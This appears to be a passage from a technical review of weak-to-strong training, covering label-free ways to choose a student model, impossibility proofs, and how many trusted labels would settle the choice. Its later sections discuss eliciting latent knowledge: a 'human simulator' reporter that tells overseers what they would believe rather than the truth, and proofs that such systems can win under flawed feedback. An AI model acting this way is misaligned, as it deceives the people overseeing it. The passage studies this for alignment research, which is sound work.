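Training on wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the two datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove for linear classifiers that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can cause large errors on new data. In their experiments on artificial and real datasets, models that did better on the original data sometimes did worse on the new data. They did not study a weak model's errors, but if those errors caused the same reversal in students, choosing the student with the best score on easy questions would select one of the worst on hard questions.

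## Consistency and confidence as signs of accuracy

Comparing students with each other can mislead when they all learned from the same supervisor. Other scores need only one student's answers, and measure either how confident the student is or whether its answers contradict each other. Both kinds track accuracy well in many experiments, but training on weak labels can make a student confident and consistent about its supervisor's mistakes.

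### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence over the unlabeled questions. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on those questions, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a method with a weaker requirement in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It uses labeled examples from a related source:

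1. Measure the model's accuracy on labeled source examples held out from training.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of these examples with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Apply the same threshold to the unlabeled target examples. The share above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a student gets 85% of a set of easy, checkable questions right, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 85% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 72% of the hard questions, its estimated accuracy there is 72%. For this estimate to be right, the share of answers above the threshold has to match accuracy on the hard questions as it does on the easy ones, but the confidence values themselves don't have to match accuracy.

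The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. The arrows show the effect of temperature scaling, which aims to improve calibration by dividing a model's raw scores by a single number chosen on labeled source data. The threshold results use negative entropy, a related measure of confidence.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two runs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
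| ImageNet, natural changes | 18.1 → 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 16.5 → 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.2 → 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 8.0 → 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 → 1.6 |
| Living-17, subtypes absent from training | 35.7 → 26.1 | 23.5 | 13.0 → 11.4 |

The threshold did best on all four, but its 11-point error on new subtypes would be too large to tell most students apart. Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method works for every kind of change in the data. Temperature scaling can't improve the threshold estimate on yes-or-no tasks, which are common in weak-to-strong experiments, because it leaves the order of the confidence values unchanged.

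### How weak labels distort confidence

These classifiers learned from true labels. A student trained on weak labels learns to predict its supervisor's answers, so its confidence tends to match how often it agrees with the supervisor. Candidates A and B from the earlier example agreed with their supervisor on 75% and 91.2% of questions. If both were calibrated to the weak labels, their average confidence would match those percentages, and B would look better although it is 7.8 points less accurate. Setting the threshold with held-out weak labels would lead to the same mistake.

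True labels on easy questions would help only if confidence were as closely tied to accuracy on hard ones. A supervisor may make few errors on easy questions but many on hard ones, and a student that confidently copies it on both would pass a check on the easy questions despite often being wrong on the hard ones.

The confidence loss causes a different problem because it trains the student toward its own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the student leans toward "yes". The training target is 0.5 without this loss, 0.75 when the loss has weight α = 0.5, and 0.875 when α = 0.75. The student's confidence rises even though the supervisor has provided no evidence for either answer. Choosing α by average confidence would therefore favor larger values even among students that give identical answers.

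### Ranking models by their predictions

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 label-free scores for ranking image classifiers, although some also need labeled source data. They argue that a good model should be confident and should also use all the classes, since a failing model often assigns most images to a few of them. Their best score, the nuclear norm, reflects both properties. To compute it, they put the model's probabilities in a table with one row per image and one column per class, add up the singular values (a measure of how much the rows vary in independent directions), and rescale the sum.

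The table shows rank correlations with true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship:

| Score | Average over three groups of datasets | ImageNet group | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.656 | 0.809 | 0.192 |
| Threshold | 0.760 | 0.942 | 0.111 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.883 | 0.935 | 0.772 |

Both confidence scores were nearly useless as signs of accuracy on Camelyon17, where 45 models classified tissue images by whether they showed a tumor. This is a reason for caution in weak-to-strong training because Camelyon17 is the only two-class task in the comparison.

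The nuclear norm did much better there, but it can't detect a confident imitator. For a model that is completely certain of every answer and answers "yes" on a share q of the questions, it equals:

(√q + √(1 − q)) / √2

This reaches its maximum of 1 when q is one half, whichever questions get a "yes". A student that copies a balanced supervisor with full confidence would therefore score the same as a perfect student. If only 10% of the correct answers were "yes", the perfect student would score 0.89, less than a student that wrongly answered "yes" half the time. Deng and colleagues also found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one.

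### Calibrating confidence from two samples

Language models that reason before answering can give different answers when sampled repeatedly on the same question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) samples two responses to each unlabeled question and records whether the final answers agree. One comparison is a noisy measure of the model's consistency on that question, so the method pools comparisons from many questions. It uses them to fit a step function that predicts agreement from an existing confidence score, such as the average probability of the words in the response. Estimating confidence on a new question then requires only one response.

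The study covered 36 combinations of model and dataset, using nine models and five tasks in math and question answering. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
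| Word probabilities adjusted by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Score learned from agreement, five samples per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 samples per test question | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Score learned from true labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Using a model's agreement with itself removed most of the calibration error without any true labels. But the method's mathematical guarantee covers how often the model agrees with itself, not how often it is right. Zollo and colleagues warn that the method may inherit answers that are consistently wrong.

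Their experiments are about judging individual answers, not choosing the best of several models. The step function adds little to that choice, because the confidences it assigns average out to the share of question pairs that agreed in the calibration data. Choosing the student with the highest average confidence would therefore mean choosing the one whose answers agree most often. Training by majority vote can raise that average while accuracy collapses.

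### Three kinds of consistency

Repeating the same question tests only whether a model is stable. Consistency checks change the question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer:

- **Order:** if a student prefers reply A to reply B, it should still prefer A when B comes first.
- **Negation:** the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.
- **Related questions:** two different final answers to the same math problem can't both be correct.

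These checks can prove that a student makes mistakes. If it accepts both a statement and its negation, or rejects both, one of the two answers must be wrong. A student that does this on 10% of pairs therefore gets at least 5% of the individual answers wrong. The checks can't put an upper limit on the error rate, because a student can be wrong about every pair without contradicting itself.

Contrast-consistent search turns the negation check into a score. This is the 2022 method for training probes without labels, and for each question its loss is:

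loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probe's probability that "yes" is the correct answer, and p₂ is its probability that "no" is. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Values of 0.5 for both are consistent, but the second term raises the loss to 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations for each answer so that the probe can't just detect which word ends the text.

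Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for probes trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose where to read activations in models with a separate encoder and decoder, taking whichever part generally gave the lower loss. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. So a consistent direction inside a model can sometimes be more reliable than the model's answers.

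### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) score a whole set of labels at once in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another:

score = α × sum of log p(label i | all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The model calculates each probability with the other labeled examples in its prompt. The second term is needed because labels would also be easy to predict if every example had the same one. The weight α here is unrelated to the one in the confidence loss.

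Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and changes the set gradually. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, but less often as the search goes on.

They then finetuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to GSM8K math problems and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

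| Task | ICM | True labels | Crowdsourced human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender from blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The comparison with ICM gave contrast-consistent search an advantage, because its figures come from the layer and sign with the highest accuracy. But Wen and colleagues set ICM's α without validation data, starting at 50 and sometimes lowering it to 20 or 30 if the search was too slow.

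They also used ICM to train the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a reward model, which scores replies. An assistant trained with this reward model did as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

ICM did no better than chance when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The labels followed this rule without exception, but the model's concept of a good poem would not suggest it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a general explanation. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labeling as ways of finding answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when that model approximates the process that generated the data well.

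A supervisor could apply the same score to finished students by having each one label the same questions and checking which student's labels are most coherent according to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a model gave better answers when the examples in its prompt had ICM's labels than when they had equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the score would have trouble detecting the errors that remain in ICM's labels, because those errors fit that understanding too.

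### Training a student to be consistent

In Anthropic's automated study, AI agents built one method that optimizes consistency directly and has a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences. According to Wen and colleagues, the method first trains contrast-consistent probes on the strong model's layers and keeps the layer with the lowest loss. Each example gets a weight equal to the higher of the probe's and the supervisor's confidences if the two agree on it, and a much smaller weight if they disagree. The student then trains for one pass on examples drawn according to these weights.

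The next stage doesn't use labels. It makes a small random change to the student's added weights, tries the opposite change too, and moves toward whichever does better on 200 unlabeled training examples. The score to maximize is:

average of (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

p is the probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and p′ is the probability that reply B is better when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. A student that is always certain that the first reply is better scores 0. The method discards the most extreme predictions from its 16 seeds before averaging the rest.

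The high PGR shows that optimizing this score is compatible with good results when the student starts from weighted weak labels. It is unclear how much the score contributed, because the method also includes the probes, the weighting and the averaging, and the agents could tune all of it by PGR. A student gets the maximum score of 1 if it prefers, with certainty, whichever reply its supervisor would prefer, regardless of the order in which the replies appear.

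### A consistent imitator

The same problem affects contrast-consistent search. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of dividing questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe can track whether the supervisor would say yes by setting p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when it would, and doing the reverse when it wouldn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, however often the supervisor is wrong.

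The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

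A more realistic version resembles weak supervision. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The sentiment was still visible in the activations but less prominent. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically, so the failure depends on how strongly the model represents the other person's view.

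*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to keep unsupervised probes from picking up prominent features unrelated to knowledge by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. In a later test on math problems, the method brought no appreciable improvement when the prompt included someone's opinion.

### Harder tests of unsupervised methods

That test comes from *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers three problems that ordinary benchmarks often lack: features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training data, and questions without a correct answer. Most experiments used a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The experiments on unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter version, and those on computer commands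 used both.

They compared these approaches:

- asking the model directly
- bootstrapped prompting, which puts the model's own answers into the next prompt as examples and repeats this several times (earlier work found its labels about as accurate as ICM's)
- contrast-consistent probes, and simpler probes that use the direction in which the activations for "true" and "false" differ most
- easy-to-hard probes, trained on true labels for an easy task, comparing numbers
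- probes trained on the contrast-consistent loss and the easy task together
- ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by their agreement with the rest or by their performance on the easy task

Random probes and prompts with random labels served as baselines, and methods trained on true labels as ceilings.

In the test of prominent features, the model had to choose the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. When the prompt included a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Of these features, the professor's opinion is the most similar to a weak supervisor's.

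Changing the question often did not change what the methods measured. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct. Every method except the ensembles of the simpler probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. They also asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

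Unbalanced data had mixed effects. On GSM8K, the contrast-consistent and simpler probes unexpectedly did about as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right. In the other test, the probes had to classify sequences of ten computer commands as safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. That probe does not use the unbalanced data. On the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached about 0.75 with balanced data.

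For unanswerable questions, they mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should give extreme scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this as:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the math scores / variance of all scores

The value is 50% if both kinds of question get the same range of scores and approaches 100% if the opinions all score near the middle. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%. High average confidence could therefore come partly from questions that nobody can answer correctly. The ensembles and combined probes helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

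Canavan and colleagues did not test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so a trained student might resist these distractions better than a probe or a prompt. However, the probes had some help from true labels, because the researchers read activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search was most accurate on unmodified GSM8K. That is essentially the same task as the modified GSM8K problems, but it differs from the tests with political statements, comments and commands. For those tests, a supervisor who can check answers on one other task could choose the layer the same way.

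They also chose the sign that gave each fully unsupervised probe the higher AUROC, which uses one bit of information from the target task's true labels. The layer might not have been the best one once a distracting feature was present. But the choice of sign could only improve the measured results, and the probes still failed many of the tests.

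## What unlabeled data cannot tell apart

Agreement, confidence and consistency can all give a top score to a student that copies its supervisor. A better score might detect some of these students. Without an assumption about the task, the supervisor or the student, however, no label-free rule can always distinguish a student that predicts the true labels from one that predicts its supervisor's labels, no matter how many unlabeled examples it uses.

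### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One student, the copier, always gives the supervisor's answer. Another, the dissenter, disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of the questions. The table shows two possible cases that differ only in which answers are correct.

| Share of questions | Answers | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All three models agree | All right | All right |
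| 20% | All three models agree | All right | All wrong |
| 10% | All three models agree | All wrong | All wrong |
| 20% | The dissenter disagrees with the others | Dissenter right | Dissenter wrong |
| | **Accuracy of the copier** | 70% | 70% |
| | **Accuracy of the dissenter** | 90% | 50% |

The argument against label-free rules has four steps:

1. The rule sees only the questions, the weak labels and the students' answers.
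2. All of these are identical in the two worlds.
3. The dissenter is the better student in world 1, and the copier is better in world 2.
4. The rule therefore makes the same choice in both worlds and is wrong in one of them.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Picking each student half the time gives an expected selection gap of 10 points in both worlds, and any other probability makes the gap larger in one of them. More unlabeled questions would not help, and neither would knowing the supervisor's accuracy, since it is 70% in both worlds.

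Sometimes the supervisor's error rate is enough to show which student is better, whatever the correct answers are. If people knew that the supervisor was right 95% of the time, the dissenter could correct errors on at most 5% of the questions, so it would make new mistakes on at least 15%. The copier would be the better choice. The error rate is less often enough to decide between students when the supervisor is weaker.

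World 2 may also be possible but very unlikely. A student pretrained on a huge amount of text might rarely disagree with its supervisor unless the supervisor is wrong, and a rule that favored students that disagree would then usually be right. But we would need to know this about students beforehand, because the unlabeled data does not contain it.

### Accuracy on a new task

Garg and colleagues, who estimate accuracy by applying a threshold to a model's confidence, also proved a limit on any method that estimates accuracy without target labels. Even with complete knowledge of the inputs and correct labels on a source task, and of the inputs on the target task, a method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about how the tasks differ, leaves one possible relationship between target inputs and labels. In general, estimating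 accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

Two common assumptions illustrate the problem. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but each input keeps the same chance of having each label. Under label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the inputs with a given label look the same as before.

For example, suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, and half the people in the labeled data are sick. In a new group without labels, 74% test positive. Under label shift, 90% of the new group must be sick, because 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Under covariate shift, 64.4% of the group is sick, because 80% of those who test positive and 20% of those who test negative are sick, and 0.74 × 80% + 0.26 × 20% = 64.4%.

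| Classifier | Accuracy under covariate shift | Accuracy under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the test result | 80% | 80% |
| Always answers "sick" | 64.4% | 90% |

Which classifier is better depends on which assumption holds, and the test results are the same either way. Someone who knew the kind of shift could calculate both classifiers' accuracies by reweighting the labeled examples, but no single method gives correct estimates in both cases. In weak-to-strong training, the labeled source might be easy questions that people can check, and the target might be hard questions that they can't.

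### Two supervisors and an unknown sign

Choosing a student takes less information than estimating its accuracy, because only the difference between candidates matters. Li and Cai work out exactly what is missing when answers are numbers and students make linear predictions. In one of their examples, each question has three features, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Two supervisors give these answers:

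supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

The student can use u and z but not v. Training it on unlimited labels from one supervisor or the other gives:

student 1 = 2u + z

student 2 = −2u + z

The features, supervisors and students are the same in both worlds, but the correct answer is ½u + v in one and −½u − v in the other.

Because the features are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the error. When the correct answer is ½u + v, supervisor 1's error is 1.5u + z, so its average squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Student 1's error is 1.5u + z − v, which gives 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor and the gain is −1. When the correct answer is −½u − v, the supervisor's error is 2.5u + z + 2v, which gives 11.25, and the student's is 2.5u + z + v, which gives 8.25, so the gain is 3.

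| Average squared error | Correct answer ½u + v | Correct answer −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without true labels, no rule for deciding whether student 1 beats its supervisor can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. Choosing between the students is just as uncertain, and the wrong choice raises squared error by 4 points.

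Mixing the supervisors avoids most of this loss. A student trained on the average of their labels predicts z and has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, lower than that of a student trained on either supervisor alone. The best mixture weights one supervisor 5/8 and the other 3/8, for an error of 2, but which supervisor should get more weight depends on the world. The even mixture's error is 0.25 higher than the best mixture's, and Li and Cai prove that no label-free choice of weights can guarantee a smaller gap.

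For any two students A and B, the comparison is:

error of A − error of B = average of A² − average of B² − 2 × average of (correct answer × (A − B))

Unlabeled data gives the averages of A² and B², so only one number is missing. In the example, A² and B² both average 5, and the last term is either −4 or +4. Whether a student beats its supervisor depends on a different missing number, so it can be possible to answer one question but not the other.

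### How many true labels would settle it

When choosing how to weight m supervisors, at most m − 1 numbers are missing, even if the student has thousands of features. Each is an average, so people can estimate it from a random sample of true labels. Li and Cai prove that a simple procedure of this kind has an expected extra error, compared with the best mixture, of at most:

V × d / n

Here n is the number of true labels, d is the effective number of missing quantities, and V is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. In the example, d is 1, and V is 2.25 if the true labels have no noise. With 100 true labels, the expected extra error is at most 0.0225, whereas an extra error of 0.25 is unavoidable without true labels. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

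Halving a student's gain over its supervisor roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to decide whether the student is better. Making many such decisions at once can take more labels, depending on how closely the decisions are related. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 decisions that all depended on the same missing number, with a 10% chance of any mistake. When the missing numbers were unrelated, the requirement rose from 175 labels for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

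The theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer on fixed features. It does not cover ordinary finetuning or tuning the hyperparameters separately for each set of labels. All the experiments use synthetic data. A random sample can also miss rare kinds of questions, and more unlabeled examples would not fix this problem.

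### A ranking that reverses

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found a similar ambiguity with real language models. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent-class model, which treats correctness as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of judgments. The method depends on this difference:

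J = share of correct answers the judge accepts − share of incorrect answers it accepts

Suppose 30% of the answers are correct, and a judge accepts 40% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones, so J is −0.2. The judgments would look the same if 70% of the answers were correct and the judge accepted 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. The latent-class model assumes that J is positive, so it would wrongly infer the second case and rank the answers backward.

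In practice, this happened in seven of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. J was positive in the other 35, where the estimated probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. In the seven where J was not positive, the average was 0.37, worse than chance. All seven used the harder dataset and a prompt without the reference answer. So the assumption failed where judging was hardest, which is where people would most want a method that needs no labels.

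Asking a judge repeatedly added little information. On the easier dataset, ten judgments from the same model were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a version of the method treated them as independent, its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting incorrect answers contained the true rate in none of the 42 cases. Allowing for the correlation helped a great deal, but the method still needed a positive J.

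In the seven reversed cases, adding true labels for 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 27 percentage points to 4. But AUROC on the remaining answers rose only to 0.41, because a judge that hardly distinguishes right from wrong provides little information about individual answers.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in AI systems that have information their trainers lack. In its hypothetical example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people train a "reporter" to answer questions using that model's internal computations. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people watching the video would wrongly think the diamond was safe.

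The reporter could become a direct translator, which puts what the predictive model represents about the vault into human terms. It could also become a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If people train it only on scenes they understand, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the thief's trick is too sophisticated for people to notice.

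If the human labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this complication aside, but it is central to weak-to-strong training, where many labels are wrong. A copier is the equivalent of a human simulator, but it imitates the weak supervisor instead of a human.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two formal results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the feedback contains mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for that feedback under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the feedback is perfect during training but would be wrong under other conditions, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers. The second result applies to any training method that does not favor one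 system over another when both perform equally well.

Neither theorem implies that real students always become copiers. A student stopped early has not fitted its weak labels perfectly, so it is not optimal in the theorem's sense. Real training methods also favor some solutions over others that perform equally well, and the theorems don't establish whether that preference favors the truth.

### Knowing something about the supervisor

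Knowing how the supervisor makes mistakes can help us choose between possible worlds. If several models make independent errors and most of them beat chance, we can infer their accuracies from how often they agree. To choose among students, Li and Cai assume that each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained by the other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, this assumption leaves only one number unknown when choosing weights, but it doesn't show whether a student beats its supervisor. Shared errors would violate the assumption, and unlabeled data cannot confirm that it holds.

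Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned from the correct answers can also help. Suppose each supervisor is the best possible linear fit to those answers, using a known set of features. Its predictions then reveal everything about the correct answers that those features can express. Only the part that no supervisor's features can express remains hidden. If all the students make the same predictions about that part, ranking them requires no true labels. But a finetuned language model doesn't follow such a simple equation, and even small departures from the assumed rule add uncertainty.

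*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies a similar idea to human feedback. It models what evaluators believe an AI system did, for example that it really grasped a ball, and uses this to infer their goal from their feedback. The feedback fully determines the goal only if the evaluators' beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If the belief model is wrong, the method could treat an evaluator's false belief as a preference.

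### Labels on easier questions

People could also test students on questions whose answers they can check. This assumes that a student who gets those questions right will get harder ones right for the same reason, but a student that copies its supervisor also passes wherever the supervisor is right.

Christiano and colleagues consider a better test, in which a trusted person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates the observers fails whenever the trick works. In weak-to-strong training, the equivalent would be questions that mislead the supervisor but whose answers the question writer knows, which would expose a model that copies the supervisor. But in the vault, a reporter could pass by simulating an unusually careful human who checks for every trick a person could devise, and it would still miss tricks that no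 human understands.

Errors may also affect only one topic. In an experiment on sorting texts by subject, Farquhar and colleagues added a character whose general views mattered only for texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the character's opinion instead of the correct answer. These probes did relatively well on other subjects, so testing them only on those subjects would have missed the problem.

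### Looking inside the model

Access to a student's activations is not enough by itself to tell the two worlds in the example apart. Only the correct answers differ between them, so the students could have the same weights and activations in both. Internal measurements help only if they are linked to which answers are correct. The filter from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for instance, relies on the supervisor's activations differing between correct and incorrect weak labels. If that pattern changed on a new task, the filter could keep the wrong labels.

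Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only needs to convert the system's concepts into human ones. They suggest that penalizing complexity, including by stopping training early, might therefore favor the translator. But as the system's model of the world grows, the translation can become more complicated while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator may eventually be simpler.

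They are more hopeful about penalizing computation, because a translator can reuse work the system has already done. This would require training questions hard enough that simulating a human takes a lot of computation, and they leave designing such a dataset to future research.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then describing it. The answers would depend on the internal state without revealing what it represents.

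### If the truth is easier to learn

Many stopping rules depend on students learning correct answers more easily than mistakes. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one from an error generator. Each model's score was the probability it assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

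| Type of error | Correct solution's share, model with 86 million parameters |
|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule for each type of problem | 48.8% |

The correct solutions had an advantage over random errors but not over consistent ones, where their share was slightly below 50%. That shortfall seems to be due mostly to the wrong solutions being shorter. Correct solutions also had no advantage over consistent errors in three smaller models. They did have an advantage over a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication, with a share of 55.6%.

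Krestnikov varied whether larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, could predict which error would appear. When they could, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. A weak supervisor's errors probably lie between random and fully predictable, so the truth may have an advantage on some tasks but not others. Weak-to-strong students also start with much more knowledge than these models did. That should help when their pretraining text was mostly right about the task, but less when it contained the same mistakes the supervisor makes.

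### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These proofs show that every label-free rule can fail, but not how often it will fail. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses human abilities, with little warning and too little time to replace it. Someone choosing a checkpoint for an ordinary classifier may reasonably accept a rule that usually works.

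There is good evidence that such rules can be useful, including the results of Garg and colleagues' own threshold method. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement between classifiers with logical constraints, such as that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four real datasets.

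However, this evidence comes from tasks where researchers could check the results against true labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody can check, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it has serious consequences. Good results on tasks with true labels are a reason to trust a rule on a new task only if the supervisor is likely to make similar errors there.

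## Selecting with a small set of trusted labels

In the two-worlds example, the dissenter is either right about all the answers it disputes or wrong about all of them, so one true label for a disputed question would be enough to choose between the students. Real students are right in some disputes and wrong in others, so choosing between them takes more labels, but often few enough for people to provide.

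### How many labels two candidates need

Suppose people score two candidates on the same n trusted examples. They record +1 when only the first candidate is right, −1 when only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the measured difference in accuracy. Let δ be the true difference and d the share of examples on which exactly one candidate is right. The values then have mean δ and variance d − δ², so:

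standard error = √((d − δ²) / n)

Setting δ equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = 4(d − δ²) / δ² ≈ 4d / δ²

With d = 0.15 and δ = 0.03, this is about 660 labels, and the better candidate would then score higher about 98% of the time. Someone who has to pick one anyway might accept worse odds. With about 170 labels, they would pick the better candidate 84% of the time.

| Share of examples where one candidate is right | Difference of 1 point | Difference of 3 points | Difference of 5 points |
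|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 220 | 80 |
| 15% | 6,000 | 660 | 240 |
| 30% | 12,000 | 1,330 | 480 |

Testing both candidates on the same examples saves many labels. If people labeled a separate random set for each candidate, they would need about 1,400 labels per set to detect a 3-point difference between accuracies near 80%.

The formula also shows how much more useful a true label can be than a weak one. Candidate A in the earlier example was 7.8 points more accurate than candidate B, but weak-label validation picked B no matter how many weak labels it used. If the two students' mistakes are independent both among the questions the supervisor gets right and among those it gets wrong, d is about 0.26, and about 170 true labels would put A two standard errors ahead.

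A guarantee that covers many candidates at once is much more expensive. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For k candidates, it guarantees that every measured accuracy is within ε of the truth, with a chance of failure of at most α, when:

n = ln(2k / α) / (2ε²)

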